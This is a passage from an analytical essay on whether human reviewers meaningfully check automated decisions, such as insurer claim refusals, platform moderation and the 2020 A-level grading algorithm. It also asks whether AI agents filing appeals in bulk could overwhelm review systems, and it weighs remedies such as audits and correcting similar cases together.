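A random audit can narrow this range. Suppose an insurer picks 400 unappealed refusals at random and asks independent doctors to review them. If the doctors would reverse 80, then *q* is about 20%, plus or minus four percentage points. The overall share would be 0.093 + 0.885 × 0.20 = 27%. Those 80 patients would also get their treatment, if it was not too late. None of the laws in the table generally requires such an audit.

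### Whether reviewers merely confirm the system

Critics argue that a human reviewer adds little, because a busy employee will trust the software and sign. Some evidence supports them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to refuse over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying the system sped up payment for routine tests. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision, with little more than symbolic human involvement.

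Both examples concern the first decision, when the employee has only the system's output and a long queue. An appeal can bring new evidence and a reason to doubt the output. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed four in five appealed refusals, so their reviewers do not always confirm the first decision. However, a reviewer who approves a request because a missing scan has arrived may not have questioned the software.

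People can also notice a system's mistakes without an appeal. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who answered calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and saw a computer's risk score for each family. Some scores were wrong because of a fault, and the staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. They had other information about the families, which a reviewer who sees only a score would lack.

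Automatic outside review also seems to make insurers reverse more of their own refusals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and in the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic check. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace. The US health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more closely. The programmes also differ in their patients and treatments, so this comparison can't prove that outside review explains the gap.

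Reviewers may therefore defer to the system, but companies can reduce this risk. A reviewer could read the evidence and reach a view before seeing the system's answer. The company could also mix in a few old cases with known errors and measure how many of the errors the reviewer catches. Colorado's draft rules would protect reviewers from pressure and retaliation and prevent software covered by the law from conducting the review. They would not guarantee reviewers enough time, which was the obvious problem with the 1.2-second reviews.

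### Whether agents could swamp review

The other objection is that people will soon have agents that file appeals for them. Someone will appeal if the chance of winning times the value of winning exceeds the cost of appealing. If a refusal concerns $150 and an appeal takes $100 worth of time and effort, appealing is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above 67%. If an agent can file the appeal for $1, the break-even chance falls to 0.7%. This would help people with good cases who now give up, but it would also make nearly hopeless appeals worthwhile.

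Companies filing in bulk have overwhelmed a review system before, without AI agents. In 2022 the US opened an arbitration process for doctors and insurers who disagree about certain medical bills. Federal agencies expected about 22,000 disputes a year, but the US Government Accountability Office counted nearly 490,000 between April 2022 and June 2023, and 61% were still unresolved at the end of that period.

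Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Between those months it began accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, and it credits user groups for the record number in March. It does not attribute the increase to agents in its report, so the figures show only how quickly demand can grow once people know they can appeal.

A rise in appeals may be acceptable. If everyone refused by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 had appealed, the insurers would have received about nine times as many appeals. At half an hour per appeal, they would have needed about 1,100 full-time reviewers instead of 130, in an industry with 33 million members. The insurers would have to pay for those reviewers, which would give them a reason to refuse less often. Small businesses and public bodies are at greater risk, because they could receive thousands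 of appeals written by software and not have the staff to read them.

Charging for appeals would discourage weak ones but would also exclude people who can't pay. The DSA restricts only users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints. After warning them, platforms must stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. A company could also let software approve clearly justified appeals and leave every rejection to a person, although the DSA would still require qualified staff to supervise the software.

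Automatically correcting similar cases could reduce the number of appeals the most. Suppose an insurer's system refuses a scan because it misreads a diagnosis code. Once a reviewer finds the fault in one appeal, the insurer can search its log for every refusal with the same cause and reopen them all. A single appeal could then reopen 3,000 cases, including those of patients who never appealed. Eder and colleagues similarly suggest that platforms use patterns in dispute decisions to adjust their automated moderation.

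In 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm lowered about 39% of A-level grades in England below what teachers had recommended. Students protested, and within days the government corrected the grades all at once, letting every student keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) include this among 43 disputes about AI systems in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They found that institutions often resisted by denying responsibility, restricting ways to complain or making slow concessions. They chose well-documented disputes, so their sample does not show how often complaints succeed.

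Automatically correcting similar cases works only if the log records why the system refused each one. It can also spread a reviewer's mistake as easily as the software's. If a bank reopened every account that its agent had closed for the same reason, it might let some fraudsters back in. The bank could reopen the accounts with a low spending limit and check a random sample before lifting the limit for everyone.
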